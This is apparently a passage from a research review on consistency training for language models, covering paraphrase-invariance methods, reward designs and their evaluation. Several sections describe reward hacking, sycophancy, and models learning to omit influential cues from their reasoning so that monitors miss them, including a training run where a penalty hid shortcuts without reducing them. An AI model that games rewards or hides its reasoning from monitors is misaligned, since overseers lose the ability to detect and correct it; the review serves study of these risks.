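
Li and colleagues tested S²R² on summaries, not reasoning. The table shows how much typing errors, synonym swaps and paraphrases in the input changed the meaning of a summary, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Lower is better. SMART is the embedding method that searches for a harmful shift, and R3F is the one that adds random noise.

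| Model and texts | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| T5, PubMed articles | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed articles | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

S²R² clearly beat SMART in one case, performed about the same in two, and did worse on Mistral, the largest model. Even the clear win has a drawback, since typing errors lowered T5's overlap with the reference summaries by 32% with S²R² but only 5% with SMART. The results don't yet show that comparing segments works better than comparing whole outputs.

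### Finding the step where reasoning fails

*Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* (Arraf, Guy and Radinsky, ICML 2026) presents a method for finding the step at which rewording a question makes the model's reasoning go wrong. The method samples two traces for each of six versions of a question, the original and five rewrites. It then labels each step by its operation and variables, so that equivalent steps in different traces become a single point in a graph.

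A point is recoverable if some path in the graph leads from it to a correct answer. The method looks for steps that go from a recoverable point to an unrecoverable one. A second model learns which kinds of step tend to do this, and training concentrates on rewrites that trigger those steps. Each training example pairs a better response with a worse one.

A graph built from twelve traces is only approximate. If the model recovers from a certain point 20% of the time and only two traces pass through it, there is a 64% chance that neither recovers and the graph wrongly shows the point as a dead end.

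The table shows accuracy averaged over Big-MATH, MMLU-Pro and DROP. Each test used a benchmark that the training had left out.

| Model | Before training | Random rewrites | Targeted rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 53.6% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| Phi-4 | 70.4% | 70.3% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.8% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.5% | 77.9% | 81.6% |

Random rewrites hardly helped, so the choice of rewrites seems to matter a lot. The method can also work without changing a model's weights. *Learning Rewrite-Invariant Reasoning with Targeted Alternation Training* reports that putting 200 examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, from 35.4% to 38.1%. These results all measure accuracy, which can rise without the model's traces becoming more alike. The method isn't a Lipschitz-type penalty, because it has no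 term for the distance between two outputs.

### Rewarding agreement

*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing traces by making the model use the same reasoning for a whole group of questions. For example, one group includes whether *Control Room* and *Meeting Resistance* are both documentaries that involve Iraq, and whether *Super Size Me* and *Amy* are both documentaries that involve America. The model is given only the template, with blanks for the films and the country, and writes a short program that looks up simple facts. The program then runs on six versions of the question, which are not paraphrases because they involve different facts and may have different answers.

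The reward has three parts:

- 0.2 for each correct answer, but only if at least four of the six are correct;
- 0.6 for making more than one lookup, 0 for making one, and −0.6 for making none;
- −0.1 for each question on which the lookup model rejects a request as too complex or invalid.

A program that makes several valid lookups and gets five answers right earns 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. With three right answers it earns only 0.6, because it misses the threshold. Ye and colleagues also trained a version without the threshold, in which three right answers earn 1.2.

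Reinforcement learning without the group threshold raised the share of programs with at least five of the six questions right from 18.2% to 23.0%, averaged over five benchmarks. With the threshold, the share was 23.5%, a half-point difference that is well within the margin of error.

Several papers from 2026 reward agreement between answers more directly, mostly for models that answer visual or spatial questions. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) supplements the usual accuracy reward with a weighted bonus for agreement across logically equivalent questions. Answers that are both wrong and inconsistent receive the lowest reward. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) scores pairs of responses, one to a question and one to an altered version. GRPO requires a separate reward for each response, so the method has to convert the pair scores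 into individual rewards.

*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) rewards correct responses that agree with other responses to the same prompt. This may reduce random variation, but the input never changes, so the reward doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

An agreement bonus can also have no effect. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added one to GRPO but put the answers to each presentation of a problem in a separate group, and all the improvement came from the reward for correct answers. GRPO's normalisation may explain why. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, so if every correct answer in a group gets the same bonus and the wrong ones get none, the bonus cancels out. For example, rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0 lead to the same update as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and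 0.

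## Whether the trace still says what moved the answer

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds, "My observations typically align with B." A model might write "The user leans towards B, so I'll check that first" and then choose B. A reader of this trace knows to treat the answer with caution. If the user's remark has the same effect but the model writes only about the question, the reader gets no warning. Obfuscation occurs when a model has learned to leave such a cue out of its trace while the cue still influences its answers. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that consistency training can cause obfuscation.

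### How a consistency loss can teach silence

BCT's target responses come from the clean prompt, which has no cue, so they never mention one. Any probability the model gives to a sentence about the user's preference is taken from the target and so raises the loss, even if the sentence is something like "The user prefers B, but the algebra gives C."

Suppose a model never mentions the cue on the clean prompt but does so in 60% of its responses to the wrapped one. It chooses the suggested wrong option 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% on the wrapped one, whether or not it mentions the cue. If the responses differ in no other way, the part of the loss that training can remove has two components:

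| Behaviour | Clean prompt | Wrapped prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cue | 0% | 60% | 0.92 nats |
| Chooses the suggested option | 5% | 40% | 0.33 nats |

If the model only stopped mentioning the cue, that would remove almost three quarters of the total, and the answer would depend on the cue as much as before. The loss reaches its minimum only when both differences disappear, so a fully trained model would also ignore the cue on its training pairs. But not mentioning the cue and ignoring it may not carry over equally well to other cues.

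Imran and colleagues argue that ACT also discourages mentions of the cue, because it trains the model's activations to resemble those it has without the cue, but their experiments test only BCT.

Omissions from a trace matter because developers use traces to supervise AI agents. A second language model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Such a monitor can block an action before it causes harm. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that support monitorability in tests of frontier models before release, and found that many are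 weakening, some faster than they expected.

For example, an agent might read a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. If the agent writes "This page asks me to forward the file", a monitor can intervene. Consistency training could make the agent obey such instructions less often, but it could also stop the agent from writing that sentence when it does obey.

### What BCT did to verbalisation

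Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on a single kind of cue, a written argument for a wrong answer, which the prompt attributed to someone else. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with six kinds of cue. The five new ones were:

- a suggested answer;
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option;
- an earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen a wrong option;
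- example questions with wrong answers;
- example questions in which a black square marks the right option, followed by a test question in which it marks a wrong one.

Each model answered every question once with the cue and once without. A switch is a question on which the model chose the suggested wrong option only when the cue was present. The verbalisation rate is the share of switched responses that contain any text that would make no sense without the cue.

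The table compares BCT with RMCT, an alternative from the same paper that rewards only the final answer. "No clear change" means the difference from the untrained model was not statistically significant.

| Measure | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, trained cue | Fell in both models | Fell in both, but by less |
| Switches, average of new cues | Fell in Llama, no clear change in GPT-OSS | Fell in both |
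| Verbalisation, trained cue | Fell in both | Fell in GPT-OSS, no clear change in Llama |
| Verbalisation, average of new cues | Fell in both | Rose in GPT-OSS, no clear change in Llama |

The GPT-OSS results show the problem most clearly. On new cues, BCT still made the model mention the cue less often, but it no longer made the model switch its answer less often on average, mainly because the model followed the planted earlier answer more than before.

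Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the drop in verbalisation. As a control, Imran and colleagues ran BCT with the clean prompt as both members of each pair, and the verbalisation rate stayed close to its original level.

A more serious objection, which Imran and colleagues acknowledge, is that some switches happen by chance, so there is no influence from the cue to report. Guessing matters here because the untrained models got only 13% and 11% of the questions right. When training weakens a cue's effect, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, so the verbalisation rate can fall even if the model hasn't learned to omit cues that influence its answers. But on the new cues, BCT and RMCT reduced Llama's switches by about the same amount, while only BCT reduced its verbalisation, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

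The definition of verbalisation is also generous, because even an indirect reference to the cue counts. A monitor that isn't given the cue would probably detect fewer cases of verbalisation.

### Matching rates instead of responses

RMCT compares how often a model shows a given behaviour on two prompts. Let p be the share of responses to the wrapped prompt that choose the suggested option, and q the same share for the clean prompt. Let T be 1 for a response that chooses this option and 0 for any other.

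The aim is to reduce ½(p − q)², whose slope with respect to p is p − q. Reinforcement learning can change p only by making individual responses more or less likely. The standard policy-gradient formula weights each response by T − p, its difference from the average. Multiplying the two terms and reversing the sign, because the aim is to reduce the gap, gives the reward:

reward = −(p − q) · (T − p)

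With p = 0.40 and q = 0.05, the rewards are:

- −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21 for a response that chooses the suggested option;
- −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14 for any other response.

If p equals q, every reward is zero. If p falls below q, say to 0.02, the sign reverses and choosing the suggested option earns about +0.03. So the method doesn't teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggests. Like BCT, it isn't strictly a Lipschitz penalty.

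The reward depends only on the answer, so "The user prefers B, but the algebra gives C" gets a reward of +0.14, the same as a response that reaches C without mentioning the user. But the reward can still discourage mentions of the cue if they are more common in responses that give the biased answer. Suppose the model mentions the cue in 90% of the responses that give the biased answer and in 10% of the others. Responses that mention the cue then get an average reward of −0.16, while those that don't get +0.12. If mentions were equally common in both groups, each average would be zero.

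This may explain the one case in which RMCT clearly reduced verbalisation, GPT-OSS on the trained cue. Imran and colleagues warn that the reward can't separate two behaviours that nearly always occur together. In a second experiment, the training cues also included example questions with wrong answers. RMCT reduced verbalisation there too, though much less than BCT did.

RMCT used far fewer questions than BCT but more computation. It trained on 64 questions, with 128 responses sampled for each question's two prompts, or 16,384 in total. BCT trained on 2,048 wrapped prompts and as many ordinary instructions. In earlier tuning experiments, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to reduce switches significantly. RMCT is therefore most attractive when suitable questions are scarce.

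It also doesn't need a clean prompt. With five paraphrases of a question, for example, a developer could pull all five rates towards their average. Imran and colleagues describe this option, but their experiments always used the clean prompt as the reference. They also suggest adding a reward for mentioning the cue, but didn't test it.

In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, RMCT generalised better to new kinds of cue than BCT, ACT and AttCT. On Gemma-2-2B, much of this advantage came from a preference for the letter D, which the trained model chose on 54% of questions without a cue. This preference makes the model look resistant to any cue that favours another letter. When they adjusted for it, RMCT's improvement on new cues was close to BCT's. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMCT kept a clear lead. Since these models wrote no trace, the results provide no evidence about verbalisation.

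### When a penalty reached the trace by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

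During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty made the model mention them less often.

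If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The number it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or about 10%, which is much less than the 61% drop in wording. Someone judging the run by its wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

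This penalty targeted shortcuts rather than inconsistency. Shortcuts apparently still earned enough reward to become more common, whereas BCT also trains the model to keep the cue from affecting its final answer. The episode therefore can't show how much obfuscation BCT causes, though it does show that penalising what a model writes can hide a behaviour without reducing it. Dragan and Popa cite it as a reason Google doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

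### Supervising only the output

Leaving the trace out of the reward, as RMCT does, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Imran and colleagues cite *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues that describes two indirect ways it can still arise. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write its reasoning in the same style. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning.

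A reward on outputs can also leave traces uninformative when the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a deliberately wrong one. The last two columns give the share of responses that did what the wrong reward favoured.

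| Task | What the wrong reward favoured | Correct reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Score two equally good responses | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 0% | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the wrong reward. In the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped somewhat with length and code but not with the biased scores, because the traces rarely mentioned who had written each response.

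This isn't strictly obfuscation, because the models hadn't stopped mentioning any cue in the prompt. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly reason about what the prompt contains. The effect on the monitor is the same as with obfuscation, so a developer who rewards consistent answers should still check the traces.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to train the model to state what the reward favours:

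1. Train once and save responses with their rewards.
2. Ask a language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours, and keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when the prompt includes it.
3. Start training again from the original model, with this description in half of the prompts when sampling responses.
4. Train the model to give the high-reward responses without seeing the description.

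The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still exploited the reward in 79% of responses, compared with 87% before, so the remedy mostly made the exploitation easier to detect. It also caused more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, especially in the scoring task.

In another test, Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the trained models to an untrained one. In the length task, traces from ordinary training made the untrained model exceed the limit about as often as traces that openly stated the reward. The ordinary traces listed many topics to cover, which led to a long response. A trace can strongly influence the output without making the reason clear to a reader.

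### Making the answer depend on the trace

Counterfactual sensitivity regularisation trains a model to change its answer when a step in its trace is broken. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for tasks with clear operators, such as arithmetic. Each training step works as follows:

1. Let the model write a trace and an answer.
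2. Swap one operator in the trace. For example, "12 − 4 = 8 apples left" becomes "12 + 4 = 8 apples left".
3. Compute the answer probabilities again from the broken trace.
4. Update the model to increase the difference between the two sets of probabilities while keeping the original answer correct.

The objective is:

total loss = task loss − λ · KL(answer after original trace ‖ answer after broken trace)

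The minus sign makes this the opposite of a consistency loss. If the model gives the answer 8 a probability of 0.95 after both traces, the KL divergence is zero and the term does not lower the loss. If the probability of 8 falls to 0.10 after the broken trace and only one other answer is possible, the divergence is about 2 nats, which lowers the loss by about 1 at the paper's setting of λ = 0.5.

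The two kinds of loss can work together because they apply to different changes. A model can ignore the wording of a question but still respond to an error in its own arithmetic. Shihab and colleagues therefore also measured how often the answer stayed the same when the trace was paraphrased. The table shows their results for Llama 2 on GSM8K. Process supervision here means fine-tuning on traces that people had marked as correct.

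| Training | Accuracy | Answer changed after an operator swap | Answer survived a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.4% | 21.3% | 78.2% |
| Process supervision | 76.1% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | 74.8% | 88.6% | 92.5% |

Results on logic and planning problems were similar. However, the sensitivity test used the same kind of swap as the training and counted any change of answer as a success, so a model that had only learned to detect a swapped operator and then answer at random would score well.

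The ideal response to a broken step is also debatable. In the apples example, the question still includes the four apples Sarah gave away, and the trace still gives the result as 8. A careful reader would spot the slip and answer 8, but the loss is lower when the model changes its answer. The loss also has no lower limit, because the divergence keeps growing as the probability of the original answer approaches zero. Shihab and colleagues report that training was stable nonetheless.

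A model's trace can omit a cue that influenced the answer, even when the answer depends completely on the trace. A user's preference for B might lead the model to write a biased argument for B. Breaking a step of that argument would change the answer, so the model would pass the sensitivity test even if the trace didn't mention the user's preference. To detect this, a developer has to add and remove the cue, find the answers that change, and check whether the trace mentions the cue in those cases.

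## When agreement between nearby inputs is the wrong target

The case for penalising disagreement between a model's answers to nearby inputs depends on the premises that nearby inputs deserve the same answer and that a model which agrees with itself more often is also right more often. The penalty doesn't test either premise, because it falls whenever the outputs move closer together, whatever the right answers are.

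### Small edits that change the answer

Suppose a question asks how many ways four people can queue with Ann first. Ann's place is fixed, so the other three can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

| Version of the question | Words changed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| In how many orders can four people queue with Ann first? | None | 6 |
| Ann heads a line of four. Count the possible arrangements. | Nearly all | 6 |
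| In how many orders can four people queue with Ann not first? | 1 | 18 |
| In how many orders can five people queue with Ann first? | 1 | 24 |
| In how many orders can four people queue with Ann beside Bob? | 2 | 12 |

The old method still works with five people, but it fails when Ann must stand beside Bob. The solver then has to treat the pair as one person and double the result, because either of them can stand in front.

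If a model answers all five inputs correctly, the total variation between its answers to the original and the paraphrase is 0, and between its answers to the original and each of the other three it is 1. A penalty that divides by the number of changed words is therefore largest for the one-word edits, where the answer should change. Training on such pairs teaches the model over-invariance, which means giving the same answer even though the edit changed the correct one.

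*MATH-Perturb* (2025) builds a benchmark on this distinction. Its "simple" edits leave the original method usable, while its "hard" edits are about as small in edit distance but make that method fail. In the benchmark's worked example, models apply a shortcut that solves the original and simple versions, and get the hard version wrong. The paper also describes earlier work that turned problems into templates and varied the numbers. Several leading models scored lower with the new numbers, although the problems needed the same skills.

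*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed. Human participants and 46 open-weight models made similar mistakes, and the errors varied little from model to model.

A model can also be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that models often changed their answers after negligible edits to the question, yet kept them after large edits to their own reasoning traces. In one example, the trace said that a star had exhausted its hydrogen and become cooler, which supported answer A. The researchers changed the trace to say that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, but the model still answered A. Increasing the penalty weight λ would help with the oversensitivity to small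 edits, but could make models even less responsive to large changes in their reasoning.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to images of handwritten digits so that people read a different digit. Image classifiers trained to resist small changes kept the old label, and made this error more often than classifiers without that training. Some came with a mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter their label, so they were guaranteed to mislabel the altered images.

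### When a Lipschitz bound costs no accuracy

The cost of a bound is easy to calculate for two questions with different answers. Suppose a model gives "6" a probability of a for the original question and b after the word "not" is added. If the bound allows a total variation of at most K per unit of distance, and the questions are d apart, then a − b ≤ Kd. The probability of the right answer to the second question, 18, is at most 1 − b. The average probability of a right answer is therefore limited:

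average ≤ (a + 1 − b)/2 ≤ (1 + Kd)/2

With K = 0.2 and d = 1, the model can be right at most 60% of the time on this pair. This limit on accuracy disappears when the two questions are at least 1/K apart (Kd ≥ 1).

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made this reply for image classifiers in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They proved that if differently labelled inputs are at least 2r apart, some function with a local Lipschitz constant of 1/r classifies them all correctly, even after shifts smaller than r. In standard image datasets, they found that the gaps between differently labelled images are wider than the shifts robustness tests normally use. On this view, robust classifiers lose accuracy because of how developers train them, and the drop is avoidable.

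Whether the reply works for text depends on the distance:

- **Word edits.** Two different texts are at least 1 edit apart, and questions with different answers can be exactly that close. A bound below 1 therefore costs accuracy. A bound of 1 or more restricts nothing, because total variation never exceeds 1.
- **Cosine distance between sentence embeddings.** In Frias's audit, one reversed instruction was closer to its original than some harmless rewrites were to theirs. Any constant that lets the answer change fully for the reversal also lets it change fully for those rewrites.
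- **Small embedding shifts.** Different tokens have different embeddings, so a small enough region around a sentence contains no other sentence. The reply works here, but the region contains no paraphrases either.
- **A distance based on the right answer.** If questions with the same answer are 0 apart and all others are 1 apart, the condition holds by definition. Computing this distance requires knowing which questions share an answer.

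Checked paraphrase pairs approximate a distance that keeps texts with different right answers apart. A judge decides whether two texts ask the same question, which is usually easier than answering it. However, a chain of near-synonyms can lead from "must" to "may" while the right answer shifts gradually, and no distance puts a clear gap between the steps.

### Requiring the right change

A developer can also use the edits that change the answer. Besides invariance, Pres and colleagues describe equivariance, where a given change in the input should produce a corresponding change in the output:

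f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

For the queue, g inserts "not" and g′ subtracts the answer from 24, the total number of possible orders, so 6 becomes 18. In their example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also start to reject the claim that the Meiji era was part of Japan's feudal period.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes tests that could supply pairs of similar questions with different correct answers. One test edits a multiple-choice question so that the option before the original answer becomes correct. Another edits a physics question so that the correct answer becomes "None of the above".

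Equivariance rules out most constant answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct. A model that answers 12 to both queue questions satisfies the rule, since 24 − 12 = 12, but is wrong both times.

### Correct answers recur more often on average

Agreement does carry information about correctness. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement by cutting a trace after three quarters of its tokens, having the model write the rest again, and checking whether it reaches the same answer. The paper tests five reasoning models on four science and mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how often the original answer came back on two of the benchmarks, for problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

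| Model | FrontierScience, correct | FrontierScience, wrong | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 74.7% | 38.2% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 77.3% | 26.1% |

Correct answers came back more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In 15 of them, prefix consistency also separated correct traces from wrong ones better than existing confidence measures did.

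The method gives more weight to answers that come back when the model's samples vote. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model is right with probability π. Let r_C and r_W be the shares of correct and wrong answers that come back. When the two halves of a trial disagree, each answer gets the same weight and the votes cancel. The correct answer therefore wins a large vote if π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or:

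π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

The threshold is 25% with GPT-OSS-120B's FrontierScience rates and 45% with Nemotron2-9B's, compared with 50% for an ordinary majority vote. In the experiments, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

Paraphrases can play a similar part. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, observed that traces leading to correct answers tend to survive a rewording of the question. Their method uses this in five steps:

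1. Let the model write a trace for the original question.
2. Put a paraphrase in front of the same trace, and find the tokens where the model would now have written something else.
3. Pick the token with the largest gap between its own probability and that of the model's new first choice.
4. Try several alternatives at that point, and finish the trace for the original question and for each paraphrase.
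5. Choose the answer on which the original and the paraphrases agree most often.

In one of their examples, a single token determined whether the model answered correctly. The task was to find the number of children among 10,000 spectators, of whom 7,000 were men and the rest included five times as many children as women. The model started to calculate the number of women, counted all 3,000 of the others as women, and answered 15,000. When the researchers changed one token so that it calculated the number of "remaining" spectators instead, it reached the right answer, 2,500.

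Embedding shifts provide similar evidence. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) found that most tokens in a trace barely react to small shifts, and that the few sensitive ones help locate reasoning errors. The signal is imprecise, though. In one case, several other tokens scored higher than the first wrong one.

### Wrong answers can be stable too

Many cases do not follow the averages. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut traces at many points and measured how often new continuations reached the same final answer. Correct answers were not always more stable, and models could settle on a wrong answer very early. This is compatible with the prefix results, in which GPT-OSS-120B's wrong AIME answers recurred 62% of the time.

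A correct answer can also be unstable because it was a guess. Bachmann and colleagues looked for correct traces in which the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end. On AIME 2024, these made up 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and none of those from Qwen3-32B. The model would rarely produce such a guess again, even though it was right.

Repeating the same prompt can be even less informative. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models used a statistical threshold to select genes from a table. They gave nearly identical selections on every run, but some selections shared no genes with the reference analysis.

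An irrelevant passage can make a model more consistent. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam five times, with and without such a passage. The passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent, but it made models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent, even though their accuracy fell just as much.

Agreement is therefore a useful but fallible signal, and training on it is riskier than voting with it, because training makes the favoured answer more likely even when it is wrong, while a vote leaves the model unchanged. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B is right on a two-answer problem only 20% of the time, and reproduces right and wrong answers at the same rates as on FrontierScience. It would then give and reproduce the right answer in 13% of trials and the wrong one in 18%, so training on reproduced answers would reinforce the wrong answer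 more often than the right one. Training could also make the model reproduce wrong answers as reliably as right ones, and agreement would then no longer help to tell them apart.

### Consistency training on misaligned models

The same risk applies to bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, whose website lists it as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.

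They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and gave them four kinds of fault:

- Reward hacking, learned from harmless examples of gaming a test.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to broad misbehaviour. The training data here was risky financial advice.
- A spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive if it mentions "ambiance".
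- Sycophancy, learned from about 20 problems about greatest common divisors. The user's answer was always right in training and the model confirmed it, but afterwards the model confirmed wrong answers too.

Five of the seven methods, all except BCT and ACT, fine-tune the faulty model on training targets that it generates itself for new prompts. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last two rows show comparison methods.

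| Method | Source of the training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three responses | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Ranking model's choice from three decoding methods | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Response that matches one in another format | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
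| Self-refinement | Model's revision of its own draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Response with the model's own score attached | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Greedy self-training | One response, no selection | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
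| External reward model | Response that a separate model scores highest | −6.2 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani put more weight on the direction of the change. Reward hacking fell in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, the spurious correlation in half, and sycophancy in only 25%.

The large effects of BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do the task can't game it either. One appendix table gives the BCT models 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, compared with about 52% for the five methods that generate targets. But the appendix's MMLU averages contradict one another, so this is only a possibility. Scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose after consistency training, but the paper describes this as more harmful compliance in the main text and as better safety in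 the appendix.

### Does selection cause the change?

Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of k responses can make misalignment more common, depending on how misalignment varies with score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If η never falls as the score rises, increasing k either raises the probability of choosing a misaligned response or leaves it unchanged. If η never rises, the reverse holds.

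The proof uses the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. Suppose half of all responses get a high score, and 30% of the high-scoring responses are misaligned, compared with 10% of the low-scoring ones. A single response is then misaligned 20% of the time. The best of three has a high score with probability 7/8, so it is misaligned 27.5% of the time. If both halves had the same rate of misalignment, picking the best of three would not change that rate.

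In the experiments, η was nearly flat, usually varying by less than ten points, so selection should have had little effect. The ablations (tests that change one part of the method) mostly support this:

- **Number of candidates.** Selecting from 16 responses reduced reward hacking less than using a single response did, for all three methods tested.
- **Source of the targets.** Replacing half of the targets with responses from another Llama model of the same size doubled the reduction in reward hacking. Using a much larger Llama model instead nearly eliminated it.
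- **No selection.** Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking more than three of the five target-generating methods did, and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning on the new targets changes the model mainly because their overall distribution differs from its usual outputs. Sycophancy may be an exception, since it rose with four of the five methods of generating targets but not with the fifth, greedy self-training. But only one of those four differed significantly from greedy self-training, and most of the four also sampled more randomly. Some of the ablation figures are also doubtful, because the paper reports a starting rate of 22.8% and a reduction of 39 points, which can't both be right.

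Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic responses follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks vary from task to task. They compared the responses of an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model and found that the KL divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures how two models differ, not how one model reacts to a change in the prompt.

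Model size may also matter. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may carry out their hacks more coherently, but ten runs with a single random seed are too few to establish this.

### Why other studies found less sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues made ordinary models less sycophantic with BCT and ACT, and Chua and colleagues did so with BCT. Both methods move a model's behaviour on the wrapped prompt towards its behaviour on the clean one, so they help only if the clean behaviour is better. It usually is in ordinary models, which rarely flatter a user who has expressed no opinion. The main difference in Africa and Mani's work is that they started from models that were already systematically sycophantic, and they say that the targets often contained the sycophancy too.

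That explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with. The targets could contain sycophancy only if the model had learned to praise the user even in response to such prompts.

Another comparison in the paper is consistent with the main explanation. Averaged over the five target-generating methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. The earlier studies used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also been trained to follow instructions. A developer should therefore deal with sycophancy before consistency training and test for it again afterwards, as Africa and Mani recommend.

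### Is coherence a good goal?

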